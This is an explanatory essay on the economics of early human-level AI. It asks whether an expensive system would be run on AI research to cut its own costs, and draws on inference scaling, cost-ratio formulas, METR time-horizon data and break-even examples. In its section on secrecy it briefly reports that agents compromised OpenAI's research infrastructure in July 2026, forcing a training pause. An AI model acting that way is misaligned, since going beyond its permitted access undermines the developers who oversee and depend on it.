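# Would a costly first human-level AI be used on AI research and make itself affordable?

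## The claim that a costly first human-level AI would make itself cheaper

Developers of language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, pay for computing time both to train a model and to run it. Training takes months and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its responses, until it predicts text and completes tasks well. Running the trained model is called inference. For years training was the large expense, while each extra use cost little. Since late 2024, some researchers have taken seriously the possibility that the first AI able to match skilled people could cost more to run than those people earn. Those who expect this cost to fall quickly argue that the developer would run a few copies on AI research, that this research would make the system cheaper to run, and that the savings would pay for more copies.

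### Why a capable model can be expensive to run

A model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces of words that average about three quarters of an English word. Producing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use. The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the task needs. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October 2025 analysis by a group that studies trends in AI, gives an example. On programming tasks that take a person an hour, OpenAI's model GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. At $10 per million tokens, that comes to between $1 and $10, while a software engineer might cost $50 to $100. The cost ratio, which is the AI's cost divided by the human's, is between 0.01 and 0.2 in this example.

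Developers can raise the number of tokens on purpose. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers, and showed that its score on a hard mathematics test rose with the computation it used on each question. Getting better results by using more computation on each task is known as inference scaling. OpenAI soon demonstrated a successor, o3, using 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model. If the hour of programming above had needed 100 times as many tokens, it would have cost $100 to $1,000, and the cost ratio would have been between 1 and 20. An AI in this affordability gap can do the job, but most employers have no reason to buy it.

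### The older expectation of millions of copies

Before reasoning models appeared, forecasters mostly expected human-level AI to be abundant. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, and once training ends the developer can use the same chips to run copies. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumed that a human-level system would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky also sketched an early version of the feedback loop, in which the copies research more efficient uses of computing power so that more copies can run on the same hardware.

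In Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how many tasks an AI model could work on in parallel using the chips that trained it. GPT-4 took about 3 × 10^25 operations to train, over an assumed four months, which implies chips capable of 3 × 10^18 operations a second. At 10^12 operations per token, those chips could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough to work on 300,000 tasks at ten tokens a second each. Davidson then supposed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Training would take 100 times as much computation but each token only ten times as much, so the number of parallel tasks would grow tenfold per generation, to about 30 million for GPT-6. If GPT-6 were as good at AI research as OpenAI's average researcher, OpenAI's research staff would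 in effect grow from hundreds to tens of millions.

Other forecasts were similar. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted perhaps 100 million human-equivalents in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*. A human-equivalent is the amount of running AI that does the work of one skilled person working normal hours. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of Claude, repeated his 2024 claim in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run "millions of instances of it", at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

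All of these counts depend on how many tokens it takes to replace an hour of human work. Davidson fixed that number by defining an AI as expert-level only if each token is worth a tenth of a second of an expert's thought. In a footnote, he set aside the case in which many weaker AIs reach expert-level output by working together and for longer. Inference scaling has made something close to that case normal.

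Epoch AI's calculation shows how much this matters. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a worker gets through 240,000 tokens a day, a figure based on the speed of human thought, GPT-5 was doing the work of 80 million people. Using the number of tokens GPT-5 actually needed for timed software tasks instead lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch's final estimate was 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million, and it covers only tasks that the model could already do.

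### Ord's argument that the first copies may be few and dear

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares two equally capable models, one that owes its ability to a larger training run and one that owes it to 100 times more inference on each task. The same chips can run the second model on only 1% as many tasks, and each tenfold increase in inference may raise the cost of using a system by up to ten times. Ord argued that inference scaling would weaken the effect expected on the older view, in which the first human-level systems would undercut human wages from the start and their owner could spend the profits on renting chips for more copies. It might even create an initial period in which human-level AI costs more than the equivalent human labour. He saw some good in that, because researchers could study the safety of such systems, and political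 leaders could see them demonstrated, before they transformed society.

The argument applies only to the extent that new abilities come from inference, the computation done when a model is used, and Ord did not claim that they all would. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revised version for the research organisation GovAI, cites evidence that ten times more inference improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The gains often level off after a few tenfold increases, so a developer cannot turn a weak model into a human-level one just by spending more on inference. Ord also notes that the scarcity could mean slower copies instead of fewer. The amount of human-equivalent work done in a day falls by the same factor either way.

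It also describes distillation as a way to close the gap. A developer trains a new model to reproduce the answers that an older one reached with a great deal of inference, so that the new model needs much less. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go from the AI company DeepMind, learned in this way. During training it searched through possible moves by running its network thousands of times, then adjusted the network to match the result of the search. After 40 days and 29 million games, the program with search had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The network without search reached 3,055, which is professional level. Ord doubted that this would carry over smoothly to language models. He thought the process might stall early or take years of engineering, and noted that no developer had yet made it work for them.

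### Greenblatt's estimate of 20,000 human-equivalents

Shortly after OpenAI demonstrated o3, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, a post that gives numbers for the period when human-level AI is scarce. In his scenario, AI matches top human experts about three years later but costs ten times as much as they do.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
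|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hourly spending on computing | $5 billion a year ÷ 8,760 hours | about $570,000 |
| The same, three years later | × 3 × 3 × 3 | about $15 million |
| Expert hours that this sum would buy | ÷ $300 | 50,000 |
| AI hours at a cost ratio of 10 | ÷ 10 | 5,000 |
| Human-equivalents | × 4 | 20,000 |

The yearly tripling is the growth in spending. Total computing power grows about 4.5 times a year, with better hardware accounting for a factor of 1.5 and higher spending for the remaining factor of three. In the last step, an AI that never stops does the work of about four people, because a week has 168 hours and a person works about 40 of them.

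Greenblatt called this a low-effort calculation, and some of its inputs are better supported than others. The assumed growth in computing power has held up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Spending may have grown more slowly, from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later by Epoch AI's figures, and at that pace the answer would be closer to 8,000 than 20,000. The cost ratio of 10 is a supposition, and the result is proportional to it. The calculation also assumes that the AI workers get every chip the company pays for, leaving none for customers, training or experiments. If they got a tenth of the chips, there would be 2,000 of them.

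Yet even the low figures are large for AI research. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together employ around 10,000 people, many of whom are not researchers. Twenty thousand experts would add little to the world economy, but they would outnumber the current staff of those developers.

Greenblatt expected the number of human-equivalents to rise from 20,000. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was about 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 and perhaps as capable overall. OpenAI trained it about 18 months after GPT-4, which implies a 20-fold gain a year. Greenblatt acknowledged that he had picked a striking example, but thought AI's own contribution to research would more than make up for that. He also expected the methods that use the most inference compute to be wasteful and therefore to improve quickly. With a 50-fold gain a year, 20,000 human-equivalents would become a million in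 a year.

In a reply beneath the post, Greenblatt went further and said that the scarce period might plausibly last three months or less. That is much faster than the yearly rates suggest. If costs fall 20-fold a year, a cost ratio of 10 falls to 1 in about nine months, and at 50-fold it takes about seven. Reaching 1 in three months would require costs to fall 10,000-fold a year. Nearly all of the difference would have to come from the AIs doing the research.

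### Human-level at AI research first

This reasoning doesn't require an AI that matches people at everything. Ord suggested asking, for any given job, whether the first systems to do it better than people will cost more or less than the wages for that job. AI research may well be among the first jobs that AI does better than people. Researchers work on computers, and much of their work is code that tests can check, which is where inference scaling helps most. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world*, Davidson guessed that by the time AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the wider economy, it might do 40% or 50% of those in AI research and development.

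Differences in pay also favor using the AI for research. An AI that costs $150 for each hour of human work it replaces has a cost ratio of 0.5 against Greenblatt's $300-an-hour expert and 5 against someone who earns $30 an hour. The same system could save money in its developer's research department but be unaffordable almost everywhere else.

### Five links that can each fail

For a costly system to make itself affordable, five things have to hold, and the loop stops if any one of them does not.

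1. Using the system inside the company has to pay, even when a person would do the same work for less. Developers are certainly willing to spend. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day by mid-August, at the prices customers pay, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Eight hours of a $300-an-hour expert cost $2,400. But these agents are not yet automated researchers, systems that do a researcher's work with little steering. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

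2. The developer has to give the system chips that it could use for something else. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI researchers would compete for computing power with the experiments on which research depends. If their ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, the sensible number of copies to run is zero.

3. The work has to be aimed at running costs. A developer might prefer to have its AI researchers make the next model more capable. Greenblatt himself pointed out that, once costs drop, the money that used to buy expert-level AI could buy a substantially superhuman system instead.

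4. Software has to be able to cut the cost. Distillation can, and so can doing the arithmetic at lower precision, which Lukas Finnveden lists among the ways to run more copies in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*. Better code does nothing, however, about the price of a chip already bought.

5. Cheaper running has to lead to more research, and that research to further savings large enough to keep the process going as the easy improvements run out. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude from a growth model that it probably would. They name two obstacles, the fixed amount of computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model.

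Even if one step in the loop failed, the AI's price would eventually fall to the human level. The 100-fold price drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini happened without any automated researcher, and if costs fell only tenfold a year, a system at ten times the human price would match it in a year. The loop affects how much sooner that happens and how many AI researchers the developer has by then.

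## Measuring what an AI worker costs against a human

Multiplying tokens by price gives the cost of one attempt at a task. An employer cares about the cost of an acceptable result, which includes the failed attempts and the time people spend checking. A fuller version of the cost ratio is:

cost ratio = (tokens × price per token + cost of checking) ÷ success rate ÷ (human hours × hourly wage)

The average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. An AI that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, and someone has to check each one. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, describes this approach in a survey of ways to compare AI agents with people. METR says the costs should ideally include everything the work requires, such as computing time for experiments.

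### Two worked examples

Suppose a task takes an engineer two hours at $120 an hour, or $240. Each AI attempt uses a million tokens, which cost $10, and the engineer needs 15 minutes, worth $30, to check the result.

| | 50% success rate | 90% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 2 | 1.11 |
| Running the AI | $20 | $11 |
| Checking | $60 | $33 |
| Total | $80 | $44 |
| Cost ratio | 0.33 | 0.19 |

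In this example, checking costs three times as much as running the AI, so cheaper tokens would save little. If a system used 15 times as many tokens, each attempt would cost $150 to run. The AI would then cost 1.5 times as much as a human at a 50% success rate and 0.83 times as much at 90%, so better reliability could make it affordable with no change in its price.

Real success rates vary about this much. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs trained models for users. An automated researcher would look for savings in that code, among other places, and at a 25% success rate each success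 takes four attempts on average.

The formula assumes that every attempt at a task is equally likely to succeed, which is often false. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third, where retrying doesn't help. An employer might instead allow one attempt and give the failures to the engineer. In the $10 example with a 50% success rate, that costs $40 for the attempt and check plus half of the engineer's $240, or $160, which doubles the cost ratio to 0.67. The break-even point is the same under both policies. The AI is worth trying only if an attempt and its check together cost less than the success rate times the human price.

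### Checking, effort and wages

Developers often let users choose how much effort a model puts into a task. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), from a company that sells a cheaper alternative, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 fully passed 16.3% of a set of legal tasks at low effort, for $2.35 an attempt, and 18.5% at high effort, for $6.40. That is about $14 per success at low effort and $35 at high effort. But spending more on the AI makes sense when human checking is expensive. If a lawyer's check cost $100 per attempt, the total would be $628 per success at low effort and $575 at high effort.

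Automatic tests are much cheaper than lawyers, but they let through work that people would reject. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a benchmark's tests. If the same held for a system that passes 90% of the time, about 45% of its attempts would be usable. Tests also take work to build. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), setup labor was the largest cost, because someone had to write and calibrate a verification script for each new type of task. An AI developer can spread this cost over thousands of coding tasks of the same kind, but a firm with a single unusual job can't.

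The formula also leaves out the damage from mistakes that nobody catches. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested 24 models on 690 office tasks and counted harmful side effects, such as an email sent to the wrong person, separately from failures. The best model, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% of the tasks, so retries would add almost nothing to its cost, but a single misdirected email could add a lot.

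Wages understate what an employer pays for a worker. *AlphaEval* (2026) multiplies US wages by 1.3 to cover healthcare, retirement and paid leave. Measured completion times, however, probably overstate the human cost. METR timed skilled contractors who were new to each task, and it thinks professionals who already know the project would usually be faster. If they need half the time, the AI's cost relative to the human's doubles.

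A large bill for AI does not by itself imply a high cost ratio, because the ratio also depends on how many people it would have taken to do the same work. Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, on computing costs "far beyond the costs of the employees" on his team, but the quotation does not include that number.

### Ord's hourly costs

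*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) examined whether the best agents were becoming more or less expensive relative to people. METR summarizes an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. This horizon had grown exponentially for years. Ord worried that developers might be achieving part of this growth by spending ever more on each task, in which case the trend would resemble "the Formula 1 of AI performance", showing what is possible but not practical.

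Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its time horizon divided by the length of that horizon. METR had not published costs in this form, and its total spending overstates what each result required, because it runs each model until more computation no longer helps, and often well past that point. Ord instead used a METR chart that showed the time horizon each model reached at each level of spending. He called the point on each curve with the lowest hourly cost the model's sweet spot. He also marked a saturation point, where a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

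On this chart, people cost about $120 an hour. At their most economical, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40. Costs rose sharply near the limits of the models' ability, to $13 an hour for Grok 4 and $350 for o3 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 went from $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks. The often-quoted range of $0.40 to $350 therefore compares one model at its most economical with another at its limit. Because o3 fails half of the tasks at its horizon, its cost ratio there would be nearly 6 by the formula above, before adding the cost of any checking.

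Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially, and predicted that practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend. He cautioned that the chart covered few models, and that METR had estimated the costs of the newer OpenAI models from o1's costs, which may have made them look several times too expensive. He did not plot cost against release date, but inferred the rise over time from the link between cost and horizon.

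### A reanalysis that found no rise

A later reanalysis of METR's records of individual attempts reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated the cost of each attempt from the tokens used and public prices, then divided that by the human cost of the same task. For recent frontier models, the median cost on tasks each model completed near its time horizon was roughly 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend from one model to the next.

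The author also recalculated the trend under a spending limit, counting a task only if the model was likely to complete it for less than a set share of the human cost. At the strictest limit, one thirty-second, an employer would spend at most $3.75 to replace an hour of work by an engineer who costs $120 an hour. Some models dropped out at that limit, but the time horizon still doubled about every three months, almost exactly as fast as with no limit.

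Much of the disagreement comes from how each side calculates hourly cost. Ord divides a spending limit by the model's 50% time horizon, but the limit applies to every task, including those much longer than the horizon. When the limit for GPT-5 rises above $10, the extra successes are mainly on tasks that take people four to 16 hours. Those successes raise the curve that METR fits to all the results, which moves the horizon up from about two hours. Yet the median cost of GPT-5's successes on one-to-two-hour tasks was only $1.29. Across models, the reanalysis estimated that Ord's method overstated the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64.

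The 3% figure has the opposite bias. It covers only successes, and at any given length a model probably succeeds on the tasks that are cheap for it. Including failures raised the medians for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but barely changed most of the others. If failures cost as much as successes and half of attempts succeed, the cost per success rises from 3% of the human price to 6%. Each attempt also needs the $30 check from the worked example, which is an eighth of the human price, so two checks per success bring the total to about 31%. That is ten times the published figure but still well below the human price. On this evidence, agents in early 2026 were cheaper than engineers for most self-contained software tasks that they could do.

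The trend is harder to settle because cost per task can rise for two unrelated reasons, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains. A model may be doing tasks that are ten times longer for ten times the money, which leaves the cost ratio unchanged and can continue indefinitely. Or it may be spending a larger share of the human cost on the same task, which must eventually stop being worthwhile. Redwood suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but its charts illustrated the idea with invented data. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release, and so missed how quickly each level of ability became cheaper afterwards.

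A tester could settle this by running successive models on the same tasks with the same supporting software, at several spending limits announced in advance. The tester would record the full cost of every attempt, including failures, and plot the cost of reaching a fixed success rate, as a share of human cost, against each model's release date. Ord is right if that line rises. The tasks would have to be longer than METR's current ones, because research projects take weeks and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. They would also have to be less familiar to the models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes how METR's sources collected human completion times, and notes that models' training data contain solutions to around a third of the tasks in one of the main sets. A model that has memorized an answer needs few tokens to produce it, so its cost ratio would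 look too low.

### Costs on an open-ended research problem

METR (2026) provides newer data from a task closer to AI research, the NanoGPT speedrun. This is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Contributors have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of them, used an AI's estimates of the effort behind each record, and concluded that people now need about 16 hours of work for each further 1% gain in speed. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.

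METR then gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each to make the training faster. It looked for each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that held when retested. GPT-5.5 had an expenditure horizon of $2,300 and a final gain of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300 and a final gain of about 1.5%.

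The cost ratio on this problem depends on how much improvement the employer wants. Opus 4.8 achieved a gain of about 1.3% with the first $3,300, as much as people would have achieved for the same money, but further spending added little. A run that used the full $10,000 to reach 1.5% would have a cost ratio of about 2.7, since people would have charged $3,750 for the same gain. The comparison is worse for the AI when limited to changes the contest's maintainer would have accepted, which were worth only about 60% of the model's gain.

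Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens would have cut the bill for those runs by at most about 30%. METR had given every agent constant access to 32 chips and thought the agents used them wastefully, whereas the two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. METR expected a more efficient setup to cut the cost of each improvement without greatly changing the largest gain the agents could reach.

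These numbers are rough. The expenditure horizon of Opus 4.8 would fall to $120 if people could gain 1% for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if the same gain cost them $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* also notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which came out later and may do considerably better.

### Turning tokens into workers

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers, described above, uses the same kind of calculation in reverse, starting with a stock of chips and working out how much human work they can do. Epoch AI put OpenAI's computing power for running models at the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips, enough for about 10^25 operations a day. If GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, those chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate, based on about 4 billion ChatGPT messages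 a day, gave 20 trillion. Epoch AI's figure of 19 trillion combines the two estimates.

Older forecasts often used the human brain as the benchmark. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's chips could run only about 100,000 brains. Epoch described this as around 500 times smaller than its own token-based estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is actually 70. Part of that gap arises because the brain calculation counts brains that run day and night, while the token calculation counts eight-hour days. Adjusting for this raises the 100,000 to about 350,000 and leaves a 20-fold difference.

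The rest comes from how much computation each method assigns to a thought. Epoch put the speed of human thought at 380 words a minute, or about eight tokens a second, so a brain at 10^15 operations a second would use about 10^14 operations per token. GPT-5 uses a few hundred times fewer operations per token, but it needs 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person would for a day's worth of METR's tasks, which offsets some of that advantage.

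Neither method measures the cost of the first human-level AI. Nobody knows the brain's computing power to within a factor of ten, and a machine does not have to work like a brain. The token method is based on GPT-5, and a system that relied more on inference scaling would need more tokens per worker.

### Price, running cost and opportunity cost

Most of the calculations above use list prices, the rates that developers charge customers for tokens. A developer that uses its own model pays only for the chips, power and buildings needed to produce the tokens. Epoch's figures allow a rough estimate of this running cost for OpenAI in 2025. The company was spending about $13 billion a year on computing and used around 44% of its chips to run models. That is about $16 million a day for 19 trillion tokens, or about $0.80 per million tokens, a twelfth of the $10 list price that Epoch used. The true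 figure could easily be twice as high or several times lower, because the token count is so uncertain. The difference between the list price and the running cost has to cover training, staff and the many users who pay nothing.

The opportunity cost is what the chips would earn in their best alternative use. If customers are waiting, a developer that keeps a million tokens for itself gives up about $10 in sales, even though producing them costs $0.80. At night, when some chips would otherwise sit idle, it gives up little more than the cost of electricity. If the chips could instead run an experiment worth more to the company than the lost sales, the opportunity cost is above the list price.

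Confusing these figures can reverse the answer. An AI researcher might cost five times as much as a human one at list prices, with nearly all of that going to tokens. An outside laboratory would not use it. For a developer with idle chips, the cost ratio is at most about 0.4, so the AI is much cheaper than the human. Once customers want every chip, the developer's ratio returns to 5, because running the AI means giving up sales at list price.

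## When an expensive AI researcher pays for itself inside a developer

An improvement to the software that runs a model has to be found only once. The developer can then use it on every chip, so the value of the improvement grows with the size of the computing bill while the cost of finding it stays the same. This is why an AI researcher can be worth running even when it costs far more than a person. It pays for itself if:

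share of the bill saved × yearly bill × years the saving lasts > cost of running the AI researcher

### A worked example

Greenblatt's expert, at $300 an hour, costs $600,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours. An AI that does the same work at ten times the cost comes to $6 million a year, and fifty of them cost $300 million. If the developer spends $20 billion a year on inference and each saving lasts one year, the fifty must together cut that bill by 1.5% to pay for themselves.

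| Cost ratio | Cost of fifty AI researchers | Cut needed in a $20 billion bill | Cut needed in a $100 million bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 million | 0.15% | 30% |
| 10 | $300 million | 1.5% | more than the whole bill |
| 100 | $3 billion | 15% | more than the whole bill |
| 1,000 | $30 billion | more than the whole bill | more than the whole bill |

At a cost ratio of 1,000, fifty AI researchers could not pay for themselves through savings even if they made inference free. For a company with a $100 million inference bill, the same is true at a ratio of 10. If that company ran one AI researcher instead, the researcher would have to cut the bill by 6% to pay for itself, compared with 0.03% at the larger company.

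The same test applies to each researcher the developer adds. The fiftieth is worth running only if it finds savings of $6 million a year that the other forty-nine would have missed. If the first ten find most of the available savings, the team as a whole may pay for itself even though the fiftieth loses money.

How long a saving lasts matters as much as its size. If the developer retires the improved model after six months, the fifty need to save 3% instead of 1.5%. If the improvement also works on the next model, and the bill has quadrupled by then, a 1.5% saving is worth $300 million in the first year and $1.2 billion in the second. But if the human staff would have found the same improvement three months later, the AI should be credited with only three months of the saving.

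The AI researchers should be priced at what the developer pays to run them, because its computing bill is also measured by what it pays for chips. Using the list price for the researchers makes them look too expensive. If the list price is $6 million for one researcher and the running cost is a twelfth of that, as in the rough estimate for OpenAI above, fifty researchers cost the developer $25 million and need to save only 0.125% of the computing bill. When both are priced the same way, the researchers pay for themselves if they free more computing power than they use.

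### How large the bills are

A $20 billion inference bill is realistic for the largest developers. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a November 2026 Epoch AI analysis, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. This covers training and experiments as well as inference. Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training and research and $2.7 billion for inference, so inference was about 40% of the total. If that share still holds, Anthropic's inference bill is about $16 billion a year, and the fifty researchers would have to cut it by 1.9%.

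The result for OpenAI is similar. It committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If 44% of that goes to running models, as in 2025, the bill is $22 billion and the required saving is 1.4%.

Anthropic's total spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year. In 2023 it was $433 million, so fifty AI researchers at $6 million each would have cost more than two thirds of it. In late 2026 they would cost less than 1%. Each time spending quadruples, the share of it that the researchers must save to cover their cost falls to a quarter of what it was, even if the AI gets no better or cheaper.

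Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company has already committed to about $895 billion of spending, most of it for computing and infrastructure. Better software will not reduce those payments, but it would let Anthropic serve more customers with the same chips or buy less short-term computing, which it told investors "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals. Avoiding these short-term purchases therefore saves more per unit of computing than the company's average price.

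### Hiring ten people instead

At a cost ratio of 10, one AI researcher would cost as much as ten human ones. Fifty people would cost $30 million, compared with $300 million for fifty AI researchers, and would need to save only 0.15% of the $20 billion bill to break even. If they could find the same improvements, the developer would waste $270 million by using AI. The AI therefore has to both break even and offer something the developer can't get more cheaply by hiring people.

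A shortage of chips makes the objection stronger, because AI researchers need chips to think, while human researchers need them only for experiments. If customers would pay two dollars for each dollar of computing, running fifty AI researchers would mean giving up $600 million in sales.

The usual reply, that top AI researchers are scarce and extremely well paid, doesn't explain why a company would use an AI whose cost ratio is still 10 once pay has been counted. High pay can lower the ratio, though. In 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. That is more than $60 million a year, or ten times the cost of the AI, so an AI that could really replace someone with that salary would have a cost ratio of 0.1.

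Scarcity can explain why a developer would use an AI that costs more than a researcher's salary, if hiring another researcher also costs more than that salary. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers on $600,000 each and can attract fifty more only by raising everyone's pay by 10%. The new staff cost $33 million, and the raises for existing staff cost another $60 million. Each new researcher then costs the company about $1.9 million, three times the old salary. An AI that costs ten times the old salary is still more expensive in this example, at a little over three times the cost of a new hire.

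Developers do not appear to have run out of people to hire. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that the number of employees is growing by a factor of 2 a year at OpenAI, 2.4 at Anthropic and 1.4 at Google DeepMind. A company that doubles its staff every year can probably find ten more good engineers. But these figures cover all employees, so they are weak evidence of how many exceptional researchers are available. Computing budgets are growing faster than staff, by an estimated factor of 3 a year at OpenAI and 4 at Anthropic (You). The computing budget per employee therefore rises every year, which makes extra research more valuable whether people or AIs do it.

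Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a rough idea of what an employee might be worth. In May 2026, annual revenue per employee was about $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI. Those figures make $6 million for an AI researcher look less extravagant. But they are averages, and much of the revenue pays for chips. One more researcher could add far more or far less than $14 million.

The scarcity of human researchers matters most when a developer wants a large number of AI researchers. A developer that wants fifty can probably hire people instead, but it couldn't hire enough people to match the 20,000 in Greenblatt's scenario. That is about twice the combined staff of the leading developers, and training that many people would take years even with unlimited money.

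### Speed, shared knowledge and secrecy

AI researchers can also work around the clock, so their results arrive sooner. Fifty AI instances running without a break put in 100,000 hours in 12 weeks, while fifty people working 40 hours a week need about a year. This does not make the work cheaper, since an instance that runs for four times as many hours costs four times as much.

An earlier result is valuable when the bill is large. If the 100,000 hours of work lead to a 2% saving on the $20 billion bill, the saving is worth about $33 million a month. Finding it nine months sooner gains $300 million, slightly more than the extra $270 million that the AI costs. With a 1.5% saving, the gain is $225 million, so people would be the better choice. The calculation assumes that all the savings arrive at the end of the project and that experiments don't hold up the AI. It also assumes that the company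 can't finish in three months by hiring 200 people.

A new employee may take months to learn a developer's code and tools, but the developer can start another copy of an AI with the same notes and instructions as the first. OpenAI has some evidence that its agents already use internal knowledge. In 2026, attendance fell at regular sessions where several of its teams helped researchers fix problems with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This shows that agents can take over support work, but it is weaker evidence that they can replace researchers, because high-level planning still accounted for a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. Copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots, so ten copies may try fewer approaches than ten people would.

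Secrecy is another possible advantage, since an AI instance can't resign and take ideas to a rival, as an employee can. But AI agents can also create security problems, which a company would have to weigh against this advantage. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks.

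Despite these replies, the objection still holds for a small team doing ordinary engineering with AIs that cost ten times as much as people. But a developer can hire every suitable person it can find and then add AI researchers as long as each one saves more than it costs. At this scale, it is unlikely to lack the money for both. According to Nolan, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. The AIs would have to find savings that the larger human staff had missed, so it would be harder for them to pay for themselves than it looks from the table.

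Developers already seem willing to spend heavily on AI for each researcher. In August, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers each spent more than $7,000 a day at list prices, which comes to more than $1.75 million over 250 working days. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. If the heaviest users' spending grew that fast, it would pass $6 million a year within two months. This money pays for many agents directed by one person, so it shows what OpenAI will spend to make a researcher more productive, not what it would pay to replace one.

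Outside the developers, The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes 100 coding agents that cost about $13,000 each a month, or $156,000 a year. With cheaper settings, each cost about $36,000 a year. The AI researcher in the example would cost roughly 40 times as much as an agent at the higher price, so a developer could use ordinary agents for routine work and keep the costly system for problems those agents can't solve.

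### Selling the capacity to customers

A developer could also use the chips to earn money from customers. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. That is a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar spent. At this rate, the $300 million of computing that the fifty AI researchers use would bring in about $600 million.

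The researchers still need to cut the inference bill by only 1.5%, because that frees $300 million of computing, which the company can also sell for $600 million. This holds as long as customers want the extra capacity. They apparently did in April 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough computing power to meet demand. If demand weakened, the freed chips would be worth less, but so would the chips that the researchers occupy.

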